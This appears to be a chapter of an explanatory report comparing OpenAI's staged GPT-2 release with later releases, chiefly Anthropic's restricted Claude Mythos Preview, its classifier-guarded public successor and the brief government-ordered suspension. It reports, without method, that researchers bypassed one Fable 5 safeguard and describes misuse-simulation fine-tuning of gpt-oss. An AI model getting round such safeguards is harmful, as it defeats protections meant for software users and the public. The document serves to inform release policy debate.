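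The leak did Stability AI little harm, because the company had always intended to publish. It would have been a much bigger problem for a developer that wanted nine months to study the risks. The next year, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that it offered to researchers on application, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

OpenAI had kept its group of GPT-2 partners small to prevent the model from leaking. A developer can share weights with a handful of partners for months without a leak, but perhaps for only a few days with a large research community. Hosted access lets a developer serve many users without giving them the weights, although an intruder could still steal the weights from the developer.

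### gpt-oss, OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both sizes together instead of in stages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July to allow for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can take weights back once they are out. Brundage had made the same argument in February 2019.

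The tests were far more demanding than anything OpenAI had done before announcing GPT-2. Its researchers imitated a well-equipped misuser by fine-tuning the larger model to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. The fine-tuned model still did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules class as high capability, and it did worse than a model OpenAI was already selling access to. Outside experts reviewed the method. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI learned from Middlebury what fine-tuning on extremist texts could do, after three of the four versions of GPT-2 were public.

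OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to what people could already do in biology. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument for the final release of GPT-2. The argument has the same weakness in both cases, since many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Competition probably influenced this release as well. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with an open model, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Competition explains why OpenAI wanted to publish weights again, but not why it ran extra tests that delayed a product its rivals already had.

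### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-2 compared

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. The company was concerned that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme for sharing the model, states that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

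| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Deceptive or abusive text in bulk | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Test scores and hand-picked samples | Thousands of serious flaws, some of them already fixed |
| Early access | Four research partners, named six months later | About 50 organisations, most of them responsible for important software |
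| Time until general release | 264 days | 63 days |
| What the public received | The weights of the withheld model | Hosted access to a later model with safeguards |

**Measured capability.** Anthropic's evidence in April included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and another in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the problem. Outsiders could check such findings because a flaw in a program either exists or doesn't. Nobody could have checked OpenAI's warning about disinformation that way in February 2019.

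Independent testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute also had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into an index. Most of them tested writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, but the newest and hardest tests showed a large gap between the two models. According to Epoch AI, some claims that the models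 were equal came from tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which had been close to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and some older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. At curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools.

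If public models could already find most of the flaws, the restriction mainly denied attackers the ability to turn those flaws quickly into working attacks. That ability is still substantial, and Epoch AI concluded that wide access to it would force people to fix software much faster.

The comparison with responsible disclosure suits Mythos Preview much better than it suited GPT-2, because flaws in software can be fixed. In 2019 EFF objected that no company could issue a fix for believable fake news. Anthropic's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which could repair the programs that much of the world runs on, while most of OpenAI's partners could only study the problem and describe it.

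The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Confirming, reporting and repairing them now took longer than finding them, and Anthropic wanted to move its support towards that work. It also added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare. A head start protects users only once they have installed the repaired software, so two months was probably not enough to remove most of the flaws.

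Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months implies a similar but very uncertain lead. OpenAI had no such estimate when it withheld GPT-2 and could not have judged how long a useful delay would be.

The lead may have been shorter than either figure. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, by mid-May, outside tests suggested a version of GPT-5.5 for security work was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, expected progress in downloadable models to make the question of restricting access irrelevant. But a rival's model ends a delay for the public only if it is available without similar restrictions, as OpenGPT-2 was.

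On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the classifiers pass these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot complete the riskiest ones. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the classifiers sometimes stopped harmless requests.

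The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class, but did not get its full hacking ability. In October Anthropic was still giving security professionals access in three tiers, based on their work. OpenAI could not have released GPT-2 this way, because a person who writes a fake comment asks for the same kind of text as a person who writes a real one, and anyone with the weights can remove a filter.

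On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it called its new safeguards robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders who could earn rewards had found no general way around them. Despite this work, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the safeguards improved unusually fast in the last week. Still, Anthropic had at least named the condition it had to meet in April, which OpenAI never did for GPT-2.

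### A model taken back

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to cut off all its customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality immediately. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

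The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique exposed only routine abilities that several weaker models also had. Anthropic objected that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it also trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

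This tested the main advantage of hosted access. Anthropic could withdraw a model within hours, repair a safeguard and restore the service. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. But a developer that can switch off a model can also be made to do so, and by Anthropic's account the evidence for withdrawing this one was weak. A mistaken withdrawal would not have affected people who had downloaded the model.

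### Did GPT-2 lead to any of this?

GPT-2's influence on several developers in 2019 is well documented. OpenAI also cited GPT-2 when it explained why it would not publish GPT-3's weights, but the lesson it drew was about the limits of staged release, and it had a strong financial reason to withhold the weights anyway.

The connection with Mythos Preview is much less direct. Anthropic did not mention GPT-2 when it announced the restriction or when it launched Fable 5. The link is through its founders, who included Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both defended the delay in 2019. They almost certainly remembered the episode, but people who had never heard of GPT-2 might also have hesitated to release a model that could break into widely used software.

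GPT-2's delayed release does not seem to have made restricted launches standard practice, because they still looked unusual in 2026. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called Anthropic's restricted launch a departure from how companies had released their leading proprietary models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the limits on Fable 5 as unprecedented.

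Anthropic had commercial interests too. It could sell Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and the launch introduced the model to some of the world's largest companies. Its classifiers also protect Fable 5 from competitors who want to copy it. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales and offered a lot of free usage, which makes it harder to believe that it restricted the model only to make money. OpenAI had no comparable sales to lose when it withheld GPT-2, because it was giving the model away.

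By the summer of 2026, governments had also become involved in release decisions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In 2019, OpenAI had chosen its own partners and terms, and its main worry about other organisations had been whether they would follow its example.

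## How observers have judged the delay

Nine days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August 2019, MIT Technology Review published a range of opinions on the policy so far. The people it quoted disagreed about whether delaying the model had been worthwhile, though none argued that GPT-2 itself was very dangerous.

### The first verdicts

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the best case for the delay. He argued that if the AI community ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person in every area, it would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. He had made a similar argument to the US Congress in June 2019, describing staged release as a prototype for responsible norms.

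This argument works even if GPT-2 was harmless. A harmless model is good to practise on because mistakes do little damage, but it's also an easy test. OpenAI gained experience in drafting legal agreements and talking to other laboratories, but it learned little about holding back a product it badly wanted to sell.

Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because the debate had exposed many subtle questions about when and how to publish risky research. OpenAI was a member of the Partnership, so he was not a neutral judge. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay had done little good because others could replicate GPT-2 easily. She still saw some value in the precedent, since developers would know that staged release was an option.

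Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt to design a gradual release process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had helped build Grover and also released it in stages, so his complaint was about the publicity, not the delay.

Vanya Cohen, who had published OpenGPT-2 a week earlier, was more hostile. He argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. That seems doubtful, since most detection research in 2019 did not need the withheld weights, and the first good public copy took six months.

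Opinion also divided by profession. According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers reacted critically to the February announcement, while people in AI policy were largely positive, even if they did not consider GPT-2 especially risky. The delay denied researchers access to a model but gave policy specialists a case to discuss. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, was one early use of that case, published twelve days before the final release.

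### Clark's reassessment in 2024

Five years later Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the episode in his newsletter. His review is the most thorough self-criticism by anyone who had defended the delay.

OpenAI had been studying what researchers now call scaling laws, the regular way language models improve as they grow. Clark and his colleagues were therefore alarmed partly by the larger successors to GPT-2 that OpenAI could build.

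Clark thinks OpenAI foresaw the right uses. In February 2019 it predicted writing assistants and better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition, as well as the four kinds of misuse, and all of these arrived. But OpenAI had expected the misuses to be imminent and significant. They came much later, with better models, and as of 2024 Clark judged them less significant than he had feared, writing that "the internet still has integrity".

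Clark compared this to a saying among financial traders, that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. A trader who correctly predicts a crash can go bankrupt waiting for it. In Clark's view, people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when a harm will arrive, how widespread it will be and how severe. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a forecast to justify action now, because a nine-month delay can do little about a harm that is three years away.

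His judgement of severity has held up less well than the rest of his assessment. Since 2024, AI companies have reported much more serious misuse of their newer models, though none of it shows that GPT-2 was dangerous.

Clark also conceded that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify its list of misuses, as EFF and Delip Rao had argued in February 2019. OpenAI had warned of online impersonation, for example, without testing whether GPT-2 could do it. He contrasted this with the study of synthetic news articles, which he thought had given the discussion some basis in fact. But that study began only in July 2019, five months after the announcement.

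He had also misjudged the reaction. Critics saw the release as strange marketing for a trinket, an insult to academic openness, or the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand. He advised anyone who breaks a norm because of an imagined future to expect a backlash, and he blamed this backlash for some of the copies of GPT-2.

The essay then moves from GPT-2 to government. Clark had become wary of several proposals:

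- requiring a licence to develop AI systems
- making it harder and more expensive to deploy large open models
- stopping AI development worldwide for a time
- creating new agencies whose rules would obstruct deployment

Clark called policy "a ratchet", because governments seldom give up powers they have gained, and he now preferred a few measures that would be good in any plausible future. One was the February 2019 post's recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society more systematically. He was still confident in that advice. He had since pressed for more funding for NIST, the US standards agency, and for outside organisations to measure what models can do.

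Clark's account supports the case for monitoring, because better measurements would have helped with the errors he describes. His case against the other proposals depends much less on GPT-2. OpenAI's delay was voluntary and ended after nine months, so it was not the kind of restriction that is hard to reverse. Clark also worked for a company that a licensing law would cover. He acknowledged that strong regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected, and he asked whether people, including himself, were repeating the mistakes of 2019 in their confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3.

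### OpenAI and Brundage disagree

OpenAI reassessed the delay in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of its safety philosophy. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, and that in that case the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave GPT-2 as its example. By then it had come to expect gradual progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from how people use it, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

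Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused it of rewriting history. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage denied that any part of the release had rested on the idea of a sudden leap, and said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

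The record supports parts of both accounts. Clark remembers seeing GPT-2's successors in its scaling curves, which fits Brundage's version because it suggests people expected steady improvement. But Clark's main argument in 2019, that OpenAI was practising for AGI, was also right, and a laboratory can want practice whether it expects AGI to come suddenly or slowly. The figure of "100%" is too strong, because OpenAI did not announce any stages until May 2019.

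Brundage was more worried about what OpenAI would do next. He thought the statement would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act on a concern, and that without it OpenAI would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's statement did not mention staged deployment. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that OpenAI had not made the case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but some new systems could differ greatly from the last. That possibility is a reason to keep staged release available. Nolan describes staged deployment more broadly than publishing a family of models by size, and includes letting a small group of internal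 testers use one model before a larger group gets it.

### What the lack of harm can show

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns about GPT-2 "look silly now, but that's hindsight". Nobody has documented serious harm from the model, but when critics demanded the immediate release of the full weights in February 2019, nobody understood what the effects would be. Mowshowitz feared that if people remembered only that OpenAI had looked silly, without working out why the decision was a mistake, they would respond too late to a more dangerous model.

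A simple formula shows what a fair judgement of the decision has to consider. Let p be the chance, on the evidence available in February 2019, that people would do serious harm with the model if OpenAI released it at once. Let H be the size of that harm, r the share of it that a delay would prevent, and C the cost of waiting. The delay was worthwhile if

p × r × H > C.

With invented figures of 5% for p and one half for r, the harm would have to be more than 40 times as large as the loss from waiting to justify the delay. If p was 5%, there was a 95% chance that nothing bad would happen, so the lack of harm hardly helps to decide whether the true chance was 5% or zero. It would be strong evidence against a claim that harm was nearly certain, but OpenAI had said it was unsure.

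The stronger criticisms dispute one or more of these quantities. Huyen thought r was small because GPT-2 was easy to copy. Cohen thought C was large because defenders lost time. Clark concluded in 2024 that he and his colleagues had exaggerated how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be, which lowers p and H for the period a delay could affect. Brundage argued that the caution was reasonable given what OpenAI knew then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

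Observers can learn more from many outcomes than from one. Suppose a laboratory delays ten models, each time estimating a 20% chance of serious harm, then releases them all and no harm follows. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, this would happen only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Observers would have some reason to suspect the laboratory of exaggerating the risk, though they would still need to check whether its precautions had prevented the harm.

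The absence of harm does not show that the delay worked, either. Reports of misuse were still rare in the months after the final release. If the delay had been preventing widespread abuse, that abuse should have begun that winter unless new defences stopped it, and websites had had little time to install any. More likely, few people both wanted to misuse GPT-2 and could gain much from doing so.

Mowshowitz also gives the delay too much credit when he writes that OpenAI tested whether the model was harmless "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". OpenAI could withhold the next model, but it could not turn off the ones that people had already downloaded. Elsewhere in the essay, he distinguishes between open and closed models, arguing that a developer can responsibly release closed ones more aggressively because it has better options if something goes wrong.

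### GPT-2 in the dispute over Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, journalists quickly compared the decision to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argued that GPT-2 had shown that laboratories need not release everything. The industry, it said, then stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them. It argued that Anthropic had returned to withholding, with much better evidence than OpenAI had. The article quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution to be warranted this time.

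The Economist reached a similar view in *Mythical monster* (2026). It noted that laboratories had built far more powerful models than GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon", and that Anthropic stood to gain if people thought its model was brilliant. But it thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "might be right" this time, partly because the software flaws Anthropic reported were serious and partly because other companies, including its competitor Google, had joined the effort to fix them.

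Both articles repeat the claim that OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though OpenAI never used those words. This account presents the caution about GPT-2 as a confident warning that proved false, and the caution about Mythos Preview as a second warning from some of the same people.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, judged the delay more harshly. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after Anthropic launched a public model of the same class in June, he pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had all co-written OpenAI's 2019 post. He accused them of using the same tactic for seven years: "scare, hype (evoking media interest), and (eventually) release". He added that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warnings.

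Marcus is right about the incentive, since a company that warns about its own model also advertises it. But sensible caution would follow the same sequence he describes. A developer that finds a risk, waits until someone has reduced it and then releases the model has also warned, attracted attention and released. Telling the two apart requires knowing what changed during the wait. In 2026 Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws and Anthropic built new safeguards, which Marcus mentions only as guardrails it had "tacked" on. A year earlier he had told Fortune that OpenAI's safety statement was an excuse to release things without "properly sandboxing" them. Anthropic's restricted launch was at least an attempt to do what he had asked.

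The history can also make Amodei look consistent, as someone who took the same kind of risk seriously in both 2019 and 2026. That reading depends on what he said in 2019. The Economist's *Mythical monster* reports that he insisted the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2, but does not quote him.

Amodei's own words from the period are more modest. In October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest model, he gave his reason to John Seabrook of the New Yorker. Until then, he said, a piece of writing had been "like a certificate that a human was involved in it", and now it no longer was (Seabrook, 2019, *The Next Word*). Seabrook also imagines fake analyst reports that crash the stock market and a dead jihadist preacher who keeps producing new tracts, but he does not attribute these scenarios to Amodei.

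Amodei did not predict a disaster or give a date. His remark was a little exaggerated even then, because much simpler bots had already flooded a government consultation in 2017. But it has held up well, and Cornell's October survey supported it, since no respondent guessed that a machine had written the GPT-2 stories. On this evidence, Amodei did not raise a false alarm in 2019. That does not make him right about Mythos Preview, whose danger came from attacks on software and had to be judged on that model's own test results.

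Louis Anslow, writing in the *Pessimists Archive* newsletter in June 2026, argued against restricting Mythos by recalling an older alarm. In April 1995 two programmers released SATAN, a free tool that scanned computer networks for known weaknesses. A security expert predicted that the internet would soon be "completely wrecked". People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, and the internet survived. Maier (2026), in *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, accepts this history but rejects the comparison, because SATAN checked for known weaknesses while Mythos finds new ones and writes the code to exploit them. This objection applies even more strongly to GPT-2, which did not attack software at all.

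### Did an early alarm make later ones less credible?

A common worry about GPT-2 is that OpenAI cried wolf, and that people would therefore be slower to believe a warning about a truly dangerous model. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published on a campaign group's website, makes this claim about AI warnings in general. Jones argues that the industry exaggerates its dangers to promote its power, that journalists repeat the claims without asking for evidence, and that citizens no longer know what to believe. He offers no survey or other data showing that trust has fallen.

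Some loss of trust would be reasonable. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of a careful laboratory's warnings come true, but only 10% of an alarmist laboratory's do, and that a reader thinks a particular laboratory is equally likely to be either kind. The reader should give its first warning a 35% chance of being right. If that warning proves false, the chance that the laboratory is careful falls from 50% to about 31%, and the chance that its next warning is right falls to about 25%. One false alarm can therefore reduce trust noticeably without making the next warning worthless.

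Even an honest developer that warns of a 10% risk will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. This should do less damage to the credibility of later warnings if the developer said only that it was unsure. The press may therefore have increased the damage from GPT-2 by reporting OpenAI's uncertainty as a claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

No study appears to have measured whether GPT-2 lowered trust in later warnings. Measuring this now would be hard, because many other things have changed how people see AI companies since 2019, and most of the public had probably never heard of GPT-2. Events in 2026 suggest that any effect on well-informed people was small. The Economist and Willison knew the history or the publicity value of such warnings, but still took Anthropic's seriously. Apple, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic's programme, and the US government soon imposed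 a stricter limit than the company thought justified.

But these people and organisations could examine the flaws themselves or ask somebody who had. Most of the public has to rely on the developer's reputation, so an earlier false alarm would probably matter more to them.
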